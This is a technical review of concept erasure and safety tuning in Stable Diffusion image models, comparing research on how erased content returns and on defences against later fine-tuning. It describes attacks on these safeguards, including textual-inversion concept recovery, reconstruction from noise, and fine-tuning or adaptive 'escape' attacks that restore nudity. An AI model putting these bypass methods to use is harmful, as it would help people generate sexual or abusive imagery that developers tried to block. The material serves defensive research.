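In an image model, the layout and subject of a picture take shape during the first denoising steps. The nearest counterpart to supplying a language model with a harmful opening is therefore a test that Lu and colleagues ran on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained to erase particular concepts. The concepts were ten everyday objects and three artistic styles. The original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finished the picture.

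The results depended heavily on the erasure method. Given only the concept's name, UCE and ESD-x produced the concept in about 4 per cent of pictures. When the original model ran the first five steps, a classifier recognized the concept in 42.7 per cent of UCE's pictures and 37.8 per cent of ESD-x's. With ten steps, the figures rose to 62.1 and 54.8 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the original model alone. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the concept, produced it in only 3.2 per cent of pictures even after ten steps. STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them, went from 3.2 per cent after five steps to 21.2 after ten. So some erased models behave like the aligned language models, while others still largely suppress the concept after a ten-step start from the original model.

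*Whispers in the Noise* (2026) switches between an original and an erased model partway through generation, and its results also suggest that erasure acts mainly in the early steps. Such experiments are hard to interpret, though, because the early steps settle the subject in any diffusion model. If the erased model runs first and starts a landscape, the original model will finish a landscape, no matter how much the erasure changed the later steps.

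Developers also have some control over when in the denoising process the change occurs. The erasure method *TRCE* (2025) adjusts early denoising predictions to steer the whole process toward a safer picture. *TRACE* (2025) changes predictions only from the middle of the process onward, on the grounds that earlier changes would disturb other concepts with a similar layout.

Among denoising models, the closest match to Qi and colleagues' experiments is again a study of text. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over a series of denoising steps and not necessarily from left to right. Fixing a refusal word in place at one of the earliest steps lowered the attack success rate, and doing so at later steps had less effect. The models tested were LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and image generators may well behave differently.

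The parallel with language models may not hold for preference tuning. On the account above, language models' safety is shallow because training seldom takes them past a harmful opening. Diffusion-DPO, by contrast, regularly trains on noisy, half-formed versions of unsafe images. DUO also keeps the model's output on pure noise close to the original model's, so most of its effect must come after the first step. But the loss only raises the denoising error on half-formed unsafe images and doesn't specify a safe image to turn them into, whereas the extra training examples for language models showed how to recover. None of these studies gave a preference-tuned image model a half-formed unsafe image to complete, so whether its safety is concentrated in the early steps remains an open question.

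### What the loss leaves open

The argument for the other two kinds of shallowness starts from the way the preference loss levels off once the model has won the margin on a training pair. Write $m = \Delta^{-} - \Delta^{+}$ for that margin. The loss is then $-\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta m)$, and the rate at which it falls as the margin grows is

$$-\frac{dL}{dm} = \beta\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta m)\big)$$

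With $\beta$ at 1,000, this rate is 500 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to about 47 at a margin of 0.003 and about 2.5 at 0.006. At that point, the pair's effect on the weights is about 1/200 as strong as it was at the start.

The loss doesn't cover inputs outside the training pairs, so tuning can produce a narrow solution that works only on inputs like those. The loss also doesn't measure the effect of later fine-tuning, so two models can have the same loss even if a small change to the weights would make one unsafe and leave the other safe. The penalty for moving away from the reference model does keep the tuned model somewhat close to the unsafe original. But that penalty measures distance between the models' outputs, and similar outputs don't guarantee that a short run of training will return the tuned model to the original.

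All this makes shallowness likely but doesn't prove it. Neural networks routinely learn more than the loss requires. For example, the pretraining loss also covers only the training images, yet the resulting models draw things that appear in none of them. AlignGuard lowered IP on 200 concepts that were not in its training set, which a purely narrow change would not do. The fading pressure limits only how long training keeps changing the model, and the changes made before then may be broad or narrow.

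Park and colleagues note that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the sigmoid becomes nearly a straight line and the training signal no longer fades. DUO then amounts to plain training toward the safe pictures and away from the unsafe ones. When they tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the images got somewhat worse and pictures of unrelated things changed. The fading that makes the method look shallow also helps keep the rest of the model intact.

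### A new word for an erased concept

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that did most to spread the idea of hidden content, reported in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They examined seven concept erasure methods, which as far as they knew were all that existed for Stable Diffusion at the time. Five of them change the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer the model while it generates.

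They suspected that all seven were in effect filtering inputs. Developers had tested each method on the concept's name and related prompts, and it might have cut only the path from those words to the picture. If so, another path should still be open, and textual inversion is a way to look for one. Run on the erased model, it searches for the input vector $v$ that gives the smallest denoising error on a few example pictures of the concept:

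$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, v, t) \rVert^2$$

The result then replaces the concept's name in a prompt. This is the Concept Inversion attack later used against DUO. Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the weights, knows the erasure method and has a fair amount of computing power. They don't allow the attacker to change the weights, because fine-tuning an erased model on enough example pictures would trivially bring the concept back.

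The attack recovered much of what had been erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognized the erased object in an average of 9.9 per cent of pictures when the prompt named it and 57.9 per cent with the learned vector, compared with 77.9 per cent for the original model. For just the five methods that change weights, the average rose from about 3.5 to 50 per cent. For the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the average over all seven methods rose from 8.2 to 67.1 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for the original model. Fifty people also rated, on a five-point scale, how well pictures matched an erased artist's style, and the average rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

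For nudity, adding the learned vector before each I2P prompt raised the average number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected from 26.2 to 170.9, compared with 99.75 for the original model. This doesn't mean the erased models contained more nudity than the original, because the vector was added even to the many prompts that don't ask for nudity, while the original model received the plain prompts.

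Pham and colleagues wrote that their attack could fully circumvent all seven methods, a stronger claim than their table supports. Against Forget-Me-Not, for example, it brought parachutes back from 2.0 to 93.4 per cent but recovered no churches or springer spaniels. They mention a small handful of failures and observe that the models involved could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts.

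### Finding the content or teaching it

The main objection to this evidence is that textual inversion was designed to teach models new concepts. People usually use it to show a model a few photographs of something it has never seen, such as their own dog, and then ask for a picture of that dog on a beach. If a learned vector can introduce a new dog, perhaps it can also reintroduce nudity to a model that had really lost it. The attack's success would then show how flexible the model is, not that nudity had remained in the model after safety tuning.

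Pham and colleagues anticipated this and ran two controls. In one, they applied textual inversion to the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, the web collection they searched as a record of the training images, while Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 appear rarely or never. The learned vectors worked significantly worse for the two rare characters.

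In the other control, they trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained one on all ten digits and the other on every digit except zero. Textual inversion of a zero worked less well on the model trained without zeros. This control is the cleaner of the two because they knew exactly what each model had learned.

Both controls suggest that the attack finds content still in the model, but the evidence is limited. Pham and colleagues show only sample pictures for the controls, without success rates, so readers can't tell how much worse the results are or compare them with the 50 or 60 per cent recovery in the main experiment. Four characters are also a very small sample. A digit model is a poor guide to nudity in Stable Diffusion, because a large model could perhaps assemble a naked body from what it has learned about faces, skin,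 swimwear and statues. Running the same attack on a model of the same size, trained on the same data without the concept, would settle the question.

Vectors learned on a model with a concept erased also make the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw that concept. If the two models respond alike to these vectors, the erasure probably didn't change how the model responds to that part of the input space. But a vector that contained a full description of the concept might transfer just as well.

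Lu and colleagues have since provided better evidence, though that wasn't quite their aim. They ran textual inversion on seven erasure methods, then tried a method that involves no learning. They added extra random noise after each denoising step so that the process would explore more possible pictures, and from several runs they kept the picture closest to the erased concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the concept. The last column gives the same measure for concepts nobody had tried to erase, so higher is better there.

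| Erasure method | Concept's name only | Textual inversion | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

Textual inversion recovered most of the concepts from UCE and almost nothing from gradient ascent. If it could teach a model anything, it should have worked on all seven models, so the result depends on what the erasure did to the model. However, the three resistant models may simply be damaged and therefore hard to teach, and the last column gives some support for this explanation.

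The results from adding noise are harder to explain without hidden content. Random noise contains no description of a church or a golf ball, and picking the best of several pictures can only select something the model has drawn. ESD-x produced the erased concept in 30.7 per cent of cases under these conditions, so the ability must have been in its weights. Even a standard sampler with ordinary amounts of randomness brought the concept back in 13 to 20 per cent of pictures for ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE. The case for hidden content is strong for these three methods, at least with objects and artistic styles. Lu and colleagues did not test nudity, and they left abstract concepts such as violence to later work.

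UCE reached 71.2 per cent with a vector learned by textual inversion and 21.9 per cent with noise. The learned vector may be better at recovering content still in the model, or it may supply some of the content itself. The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from each.

### What it means to reconstruct a picture

Some tests replace the text prompt with a finished picture for the model to reproduce. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this and recovered pictures of erased concepts from models treated with a wide range of erasure methods.

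Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, give the fullest account of the idea that harmful content stays in the model after safety tuning. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which a concept, such as churches, had been erased. Starting with a picture of that concept, they ran the denoising process backwards to find a starting noise that leads to the picture, then ran the model forwards from that noise. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity, the erased models reproduced the pictures with good accuracy.

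The teaching objection is much stronger here than for textual inversion. A learned vector has only 768 numbers and must work for a whole set of pictures, whereas the starting noise has 16,384 (4 × 64 × 64) for a single picture. The noise could easily store the picture itself, so that the model only has to decode it.

Rusanovsky and colleagues respond that the starting noise they find is about as probable as the noise behind an ordinary picture, so the model could plausibly have started there on its own. To test their measure of probability, they cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them and ran the result through a model that had supposedly forgotten churches. The model reproduced even this scrambled picture, but poorly and from less probable noise. The measure therefore distinguished the normal picture from the bizarre one. A typical random draw scores about 23,250 for improbability,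 with a standard deviation of about 90. The intact church scored 23,050, about two standard deviations from the average, and the scrambled one scored 23,890, about seven.

It is still a weak test, because the probability of a starting noise depends only on its length, in the geometric sense:

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

A vector can have a typical length but point in a direction that random sampling would never hit. The same is true of the noise behind any particular permitted picture, so the probability of one starting point is a poor guide to how often a model will draw churches in general.

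A good reconstruction shows that the model can still carry a picture of an erased concept, such as a church, through all its denoising steps without spoiling it. A method that had destroyed the visual features of a church should make that difficult. But the reconstruction doesn't show that there is a prompt that would make the model draw a church, or that the model would draw one it hadn't been given. The practical risk is also slight, since an attacker who can supply the picture already has it.

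### The one test on a preference-tuned model

Pham, Lu, Rusanovsky, Xiang and their colleagues did not test any preference-tuned models. The only test of such a model used the Concept Inversion attack on DUO. DUO blocked close to 90 per cent of attempts at nudity but produced corrupted pictures.

This is evidence against the idea that all safety tuning is narrow, since the attacker optimized against the tuned model itself and the erasure methods in the same comparison did much worse. Park and colleagues conclude that withstanding an attacker who can use the model's gradients requires removing the internal features completely, and that bypassing them is not enough.

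The corruption is consistent with DUO's loss. Training raised the denoising error on unsafe images without teaching the model what to generate instead, so the output degrades when textual inversion pushes the model toward them. This resembles gradient ascent, the method that resisted best in the table above. DUO may have removed the unsafe features, or it may only have disrupted the way textual inversion reaches them.

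The erasure results give some reason to think that safety tuning may leave harmful content in the model. Task Vector, which trains a model toward a concept and then subtracts the change, held textual inversion, an attack that uses a learned vector, to 6.2 per cent. Yet when Lu and colleagues masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and had a model treated this way fill the gap, the result was a recognizable *Starry Night*. STEREO did about as well against learned vectors but failed when the original model ran the first ten steps of generation. A similar check on DUO would be easy to run by adding noise during generation, which requires neither a learned vector nor example pictures.

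## The case that safety can be trained to survive later fine-tuning

ESD, DUO and AlignGuard all train a model to be safe only at the weights it has when training ends. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, suspect this is why later fine-tuning can bring unsafe pictures back even when every new training image is harmless. In their view, the released weights are safe, but weights a short distance away are not, and ordinary fine-tuning moves the model that far. If they are right, developers should train for safety at all the nearby weights that a user's fine-tuning is likely to reach.

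Supporters of this view don't expect complete protection, since an attacker with enough unsafe pictures can use them to teach the model unsafe content as a new subject. Li and colleagues think perfect resistance to this is inherently difficult and may be impossible. They want safety to survive harmless fine-tuning, and harmful fine-tuning to take more effort.

### ResAlign: counting the harm that comes back

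ResAlign, the method that Li and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, simulates a user's fine-tuning during safety tuning and penalizes any harm that returns. Its loss has three terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}) - L_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

The first term, $L_{\mathrm{harm}}$, is the negative of the denoising error on a set of unsafe pictures, so it falls as the model gets worse at drawing them. The second, $R$, keeps the model's predictions for harmless prompts close to those of the original. In the third term, $\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$ are the weights after simulated fine-tuning starting from $\theta$, so the bracket measures how much harm the fine-tuning restored.

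Suppose model A has a harm loss of −1.0 now and −0.2 after fine-tuning, while model B has −0.8 now and −0.7 after. Ordinary safety tuning favors A because it is safer now. With $\beta$ at 0.5, and leaving $R$ aside, ResAlign gives A a loss of −0.6 and B a loss of −0.75, so it favors B.

With its terms collected, the loss weights the model's current harm by $1-\beta$ and its harm after fine-tuning by $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the loss therefore excludes current harm, and training becomes unstable. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, IP after harmless fine-tuning was 0.094 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.017 at $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.160 at $\beta = 1$.

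#### Predicting where fine-tuning ends

To minimize this loss, the developer needs to know how a small change in the starting weights would change the harm after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a chain of updates, each of which depends on the one before, so the exact calculation has to work backwards through the chain and keep every intermediate model in memory. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li and colleagues could fit only three updates on a single A100, a data-centre GPU.

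ResAlign replaces the chain with an approximate description of its end point. It assumes that fine-tuning stops at the weights $\theta'$ that minimize

$$L_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

The first part pulls the weights toward a good fit to the user's pictures. The second acts like a spring that pulls them back toward the starting point, and $\gamma$ sets how loose the spring is. The smallest value of this sum, as a function of $\theta$, is called the Moreau envelope of the loss. At the end point, these two pulls balance. If the developer shifts the starting point slightly, the end point also shifts, by an amount that depends only on the curvature of the user's loss there. The developer therefore doesn't need to store the intermediate models.

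With a single weight, $\gamma = 1$ and a curvature of 0.25, moving the starting weight by 1 moves the final weight by $1/(1+0.25)$, or 0.8. A real model has hundreds of millions of weights, and its curvature is a matrix too large to write down, so ResAlign approximates the answer by repeated correction, which in this example gives 1, 0.75, 0.813, 0.797 and 0.801. The corrections converge only when $\gamma$ times the curvature is smaller than 1 in absolute value in every direction, which may be one reason a large $\gamma$ made training less stable.

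One shortcut assumes that the end point of fine-tuning moves exactly as far as the starting point. Li and colleagues found that this shortcut saved only about 8 minutes of a 58-minute run, and that IP after fine-tuning on one harmless dataset was 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the Moreau-envelope version.

Real fine-tuning has no spring, so the approximation relies on users making only small changes to a model that already works well. It should be least accurate for someone who trains long or aggressively. Still, IP stayed low when Li and colleagues extended the fine-tuning to two and a half times its usual length.

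#### Simulating many users

A developer can't know in advance which pictures or training method a user will choose. For each update, ResAlign therefore draws several fine-tuning setups at random and averages the results. The setups vary in the pictures, the length and speed of training, the optimizer, and whether the user trains all the weights or a LoRA.

Most of the benefit comes from this variety. Without the third term, IP after harmless fine-tuning was 0.227. Adding the term with a single fixed setup lowered it only to 0.183. Varying the pictures lowered it to 0.032, and varying the training methods as well lowered it to 0.019. The protection also extended to some methods outside the simulation. A model trained with only simulated full fine-tuning and LoRA had an IP of 0.036 after SVDiff, which adjusts the weights in a different way.

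### How well ResAlign held up

Li and colleagues compared ResAlign with ESD and four other defences, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SafeGen trains the model to blur sexual pictures. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder to resist adversarial prompts. The other two are versions of an earlier defence against malicious fine-tuning, from *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024).

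The table gives IP on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, before and after fine-tuning on two sets of harmless pictures. DreamBench++ contains people and artistic styles, and DiffusionDB contains pictures that Stable Diffusion users generated. The last column gives FID before fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.360 | – | – | 16.9 |
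| ESD | 0.068 | 0.166 | 0.221 | 16.9 |
| SafeGen | 0.120 | 0.315 | 0.334 | 17.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.298 | 18.3 |
| Pan and colleagues, noise version | 0.079 | 0.224 | 0.247 | 47.2 |
| Pan and colleagues, latent version | 0.183 | 0.247 | 0.283 | 31.7 |
| ResAlign | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 18.2 |

ResAlign's worst result, 0.069, is about the same as ESD's result before any fine-tuning. AdvUnlearn started out nearly as safe as ResAlign but ended close to the untuned model on DiffusionDB. This supports the claim that a model's safety at its current weights is a poor guide to its safety at nearby weights.

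A second measure, which used different prompts and another classifier, is less favourable to ResAlign. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, 5.5 per cent of ResAlign's pictures were unsafe, compared with 8.2 per cent of ESD's. The simulated fine-tuning also drew on DiffusionDB, though with different pictures, so the test wasn't entirely independent of ResAlign's training.

ResAlign could still learn new subjects. After fine-tuning with common personalization methods on a dog, an art style, Pokémon characters or faces, its IP was at most 0.005, and its pictures resembled the new subjects nearly as closely as the untuned model's did. ResAlign also worked on Stable Diffusion XL, where IP rose from 0.033 to 0.044 after LoRA fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and to 0.059 after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

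Part of the low IP comes from degraded images. Because the harm loss only rewards high error on unsafe images, the model often answers unsafe prompts with mosaics, streaks or distorted bodies, and sometimes does the same for harmless prompts that resemble them. Developers who want normal, safe images can use a different harm loss. With ESD's loss, ResAlign's IP rose from 0.061 to 0.118 after LoRA fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. IP rose much more for most methods in the table, although the table's figures come from full fine-tuning.

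#### Harmful data and attackers who know the method

Li and colleagues also replaced some of the harmless pictures with sexually explicit ones. Once a fifth or more of the pictures were explicit, most other methods came close to the untuned model's IP. ResAlign stayed well below them at every proportion, but its protection weakened too.

They then tried two adaptive attacks on ResAlign. The first adds a reward for moving far from the released weights, to try to escape the region around them where the model stays safe. When this attack used harmless pictures, IP stayed between 0.028 and 0.052. When it used only explicit pictures, IP reached about 0.24, roughly the same as after ordinary fine-tuning on those pictures and two-thirds of the untuned model's 0.36. The second attack moves gradually from harmless to explicit pictures. It restored more harm than training on a single dataset, but most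 of the increase came only once training reached the explicit pictures.

The escape attack is a fairly easy test, because it rewards distance in any direction and most directions probably don't lead back to nudity. Still, the results show that an attacker needs harmful pictures to do much damage to ResAlign. This protection is valuable for people who fine-tune innocently, but it does little to stop anyone who has a collection of explicit images.

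### Immunization as a contest with a simulated attacker

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, had already proposed simulating fine-tuning before release, with malicious users in mind. Their method treats immunization as a contest. A simulated attacker trains the model on the forbidden pictures, and the defender then changes the starting weights to make that training go badly:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(\theta, \phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} L(\theta, \phi)$$

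Here $L$ is the error on the forbidden pictures, $\phi$ the weights the attacker trains, and $\theta$ the weights the defender controls. The attacker chooses $\phi$ to make the error small, and the defender chooses $\theta$ so that even the attacker's best choice leaves it large. In practice the simulated attacker gets one update per round, because training it to completion each time would take too much computation. The defender changes only the cross-attention layers.

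The training has to simulate the attacker's fine-tuning. When Zheng and Yeh left that step out and simply maximized the error, the model also produced poor pictures after someone fine-tuned it on an unrelated subject.

The researchers tested IMMA on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one of ten objects erased by ESD. Before fine-tuning, a classifier recognized the erased object in 1.3 per cent of pictures. A short LoRA run on new examples raised this to 45.5 per cent without IMMA but only to 2.2 per cent with it. The effect was smaller for nudity. After LoRA training, the model with nudity erased produced about 60 per cent fewer nudity detections than the original Stable Diffusion. With IMMA it produced about 80 per cent fewer, which is half as many detections as without IMMA.

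IMMA also damaged other abilities. Recognition of the nine objects that weren't blocked fell from 70.6 to 49.3 per cent on average. Blocking French horns lowered the figure for the other objects only from 64.9 to 57.6 per cent, while blocking garbage trucks lowered it from 63.8 to 25.5. A model that is worse at everything is also harder to train on forbidden pictures, so some of IMMA's resistance may come from this general damage. The French horn result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because the other objects suffered less there, yet the attack recovered horns in only 0.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 80.2 per cent without IMMA.

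#### GIFT drops the simulated attacker

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this damage with GIFT, which keeps IMMA's two alternating steps but changes what they do. One step trains the model on safe pictures to preserve its ordinary abilities. The other raises the model's error on harmful pictures and pushes its internal activations for them toward random noise.

GIFT adds noise because a model can fail to draw something while its inner layers still carry the information needed to draw it. A network's output can't contain more information about the input than the layers that produced it, but it can contain less. Raising the error on the finished picture may therefore leave much of that information for an attacker to recover. People who think that safety tuning hides harmful content share this worry, which GIFT tries to address.

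GIFT doesn't simulate any particular fine-tuning method, so in principle it isn't tied to one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Abdalla and colleagues attacked it with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, and with LoRA. A model that had lost Van Gogh's style through ESD recovered it after about 100 updates. The GIFT model produced noise until about update 600. After that it began to copy individual training pictures, but it couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. Across 26 objects, GIFT resisted somewhat less than IMMA but kept much more of its ability to learn safe subjects.

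For sexual content, the GIFT model produced noise or failed pictures where the ESD model relearned explicit ones. The main evidence is example pictures, however, which don't give a success rate. Further training on a harmless landscape prompt improved the GIFT model's safe pictures and, surprisingly, its resistance. Abdalla and colleagues leave explaining this to later work. They also note that GIFT needs a representative set of harmful pictures and that they immunized against only one concept at a time. A developer would need much more than this to cover AlignGuard's 723 concepts.

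#### Making relearning destructive

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, observe that erasing a forbidden concept from a model leaves related harmless concepts intact. For example, a model that has unlearned nudity retains the concept of skin, which makes nudity easier to relearn. Their method simulates malicious fine-tuning and trains the model so that relearning the forbidden concept damages the related harmless ones.

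Normally, an update that improves a model's pictures of nudity also improves its pictures of skin, or at least does them no harm. Meta-Unlearning tries to make training on the two push the weights in conflicting directions, so that each update toward nudity makes skin worse. It also tries to flatten the error on forbidden pictures, which slows relearning. An attacker can still train the model, but should end up with a poorer one.

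Li and colleagues also tested the two older methods with harmless fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, IP was 0.132 for IMMA and 0.152 for Meta-Unlearning, better than every method in their main table except ResAlign. They attribute the remaining gap with ResAlign to the older methods' less compute-intensive approximation and fixed simulations.

### Turning harmful pictures into an unfamiliar task

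Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Engineers usually try to prevent it, but Pan and colleagues try to exploit it by moving the model's representation of harmful pictures far away from its representation of clean ones. Learning from an attacker's real harmful pictures should then be an entirely new task for the model, which it can't learn in a short period of training.

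Harmful and clean pictures can lie close together in the compressed space where Stable Diffusion works. One version of the defence trains the model to produce shifted, distorted compressed pictures for harmful prompts. The other adds a different kind of noise to harmful pictures than to clean ones during training. Both keep training on clean pictures so that the model doesn't forget how to make those too.

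On sexual prompts, the two versions lowered the IP of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.44 to 0.25 and 0.27. After malicious fine-tuning, the figures were 0.20 and 0.26. IP did not rise for Stable Diffusion 2.1 either, staying near 0.24. Human judges gave more favourable results, marking less than 1 per cent of the defended models' pictures as harmful after the attack, compared with 10 per cent of those from the undefended 2.1 model.

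The IP figures barely changed, but they were high to begin with, and the attack lasted only 20 updates. The defence looks much worse in the ResAlign comparison, where fine-tuning was ten times as long but used harmless pictures. Li and colleagues applied the defence on top of ESD, as Pan and colleagues propose for models that are already safety-tuned. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, ESD with the noise version of the defence had an IP of 0.224, compared with 0.166 for ESD alone. The defence apparently made the safety training easier to undo by accident, a risk its developers hadn't tested for.

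### Projected gradient unlearning

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a short hardening stage to a model after another method has erased a concept. The developer chooses a few permitted concepts that look like the erased one, runs them through the denoiser and records the main directions in its internal activations. The hardening stage then removes those directions from each of its updates:

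$$g_{\perp} = g - gP$$

Here $g$ is the planned update and $P$ picks out the part of $g$ along the recorded directions. If the planned update is (3, 4) and the recorded direction is the first axis, the update applied to the model is (0, 4). This keeps the hardening from disturbing how the model handles the permitted concepts.

The projection in Aladawi and colleagues' algorithm restricts the developer's own updates, but a later user doesn't have to apply it. The mathematics therefore doesn't establish their claim that the projection ensures later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. Experiments are needed to test whether the hardened model resists ordinary fine-tuning.

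Those experiments cover one art style and one object on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with no unsafe images. They fine-tuned erased models in stages on unrelated pictures and counted a concept as revived when, among other conditions, a classifier recognized it in at least 30 per cent of outputs. For Van Gogh's style, hardening a model treated with ESD-u lowered the peak recognition rate from 71.4 to 28.6 per cent, just below the threshold for revival. For golf balls, hardening delayed revival from the first checkpoint to the fourth with ESD-u but did not delay it with ESD-x.

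Permitting pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls protected the golf ball erasure better than permitting tennis balls and footballs, because the method relies on shapes and textures much more than on categories such as "sports equipment". Meta-Unlearning had the opposite strengths to hardening. It stopped golf balls from returning but let Van Gogh's style back in at a late stage. Hardening took about six minutes and Meta-Unlearning roughly two hours, so a developer has time to try both, but two concepts are too few to predict which would work for nudity or violence.

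### Modular LoRA: keeping the safety part out of training

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler way to keep fine-tuning from undoing safety tuning. The developer can detach the safety tuning while the user trains the model and put it back afterwards.

Their method, Modular LoRA, stores the safety tuning as a LoRA, $\Delta W_{\mathrm{safe}}$. In the usual procedure, the user's LoRA trains on a model that already includes it. In Modular LoRA, the user's LoRA, $\Delta W_{\mathrm{user}}$, trains on the original weights $W_0$ alone, and the two meet only when the model generates pictures:

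$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\mathrm{safe}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{user}}$$

If safety tuning moves one weight from 0 to −2 and the user's training then pushes it back by 1.5, most of the safety is gone. If the user's LoRA is instead trained while the weight is still at 0, it has no safety change to reverse, so adding the safety LoRA later still brings the weight close to −2.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-tuned model on harmless Pokémon pictures, then subtracted the resulting user LoRA from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model then drew less nudity, even when the prompt asked for it. This suggests that the user LoRA had learned roughly the opposite of the safety LoRA, along with the Pokémon style.

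This finding also bears on Li and colleagues' explanation of ResAlign's success, which assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights in random directions that cancel out on average. Under that assumption, how much harm is expected to return depends on the curvature of the harm loss around the released weights, and ResAlign works by finding a flatter region. If harmless fine-tuning instead pulls the weights consistently back toward the original model, the movements don't cancel, and the slope of the harm loss matters as well as its curvature. ResAlign's training doesn't rely on the assumption, because it simulates actual fine-tuning.

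Kim and colleagues tested Modular LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with SDD. SDD trains the model to respond to a forbidden word as if it had received no prompt. They fine-tuned on three sets of anime-style pictures without nudity. The table gives the percentage of test images with exposed body parts, and its last column gives the average over the three sets. The figure for the untuned model was 56.5%.

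| Safety method | How the user trains | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | All weights | 11.5 | 27.4 |
| ESD | LoRA, safety attached | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| ESD | Modular LoRA | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| SDD | All weights | 4.3 | 24.8 |
| SDD | LoRA, safety attached | 3.7 | 29.1 |
| SDD | Modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Modular LoRA preserved most of the model's existing safety but could not add much to it. On a broader set of harmful prompts, Q16 marked 41.4 per cent of the ESD model's pictures as inappropriate before fine-tuning, 48.7 per cent after Modular LoRA, and 66.6 per cent after ordinary LoRA training. Modular LoRA reproduced the user's own subject about as well as full fine-tuning did.

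Modular LoRA protects only people who want the protection, because anyone who holds the separate parts can leave out $\Delta W_{\mathrm{safe}}$. The method also requires an original model without safety tuning to train on. Keeping the parts separate is the opposite of Liu and colleagues' advice to release only the merged weights, but the two recommendations suit different situations. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can keep all the parts on its own servers and attach the safety LoRA every time, while a developer who publishes the parts relies on users to attach it.

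### Would these defences work with preference tuning?

None of these seven defences starts from a preference-tuned model. IMMA's relearning tests, Meta-Unlearning, projected gradient unlearning and Modular LoRA all build on erasure methods such as ESD. Pan and colleagues start from either ordinary Stable Diffusion or an erased version of it. ResAlign and GIFT start from ordinary Stable Diffusion and add their own training against harmful images.

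Modular LoRA would be easy to combine with AlignGuard, whose safety tuning is already a LoRA. ResAlign could also use a preference loss in place of its harm loss. There is reason to expect this to help, because Diffusion-DPO nearly stops training on a pair once the pair's margin is large. If simulated fine-tuning cut that margin from 0.006 to 0.001, the training signal measured after the fine-tuning would be about a hundred times as strong, with the loss's constant at 1,000. Training would then resume on the pairs whose safety was easiest to undo. Li and colleagues tried ResAlign with the losses from ESD and Ablating Concepts, but not with a preference loss.

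## The case that lasting safety must come from the training data or from outside the weights

The defences described so far change a model that has already learned from harmful images. Some researchers would instead put the safeguard in the training data or outside the model. If developers remove a kind of image before training, the model never learns to draw it, so prompts can't elicit it and anyone who wants such images must first train the model to make them. If users can change the weights, protection has to come from things they can't retrain, such as a hosted service's filters, account bans and the rules of websites that share models.

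Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, give a formula that connects these two ideas. The time someone needs to obtain a forbidden image is roughly

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q$$

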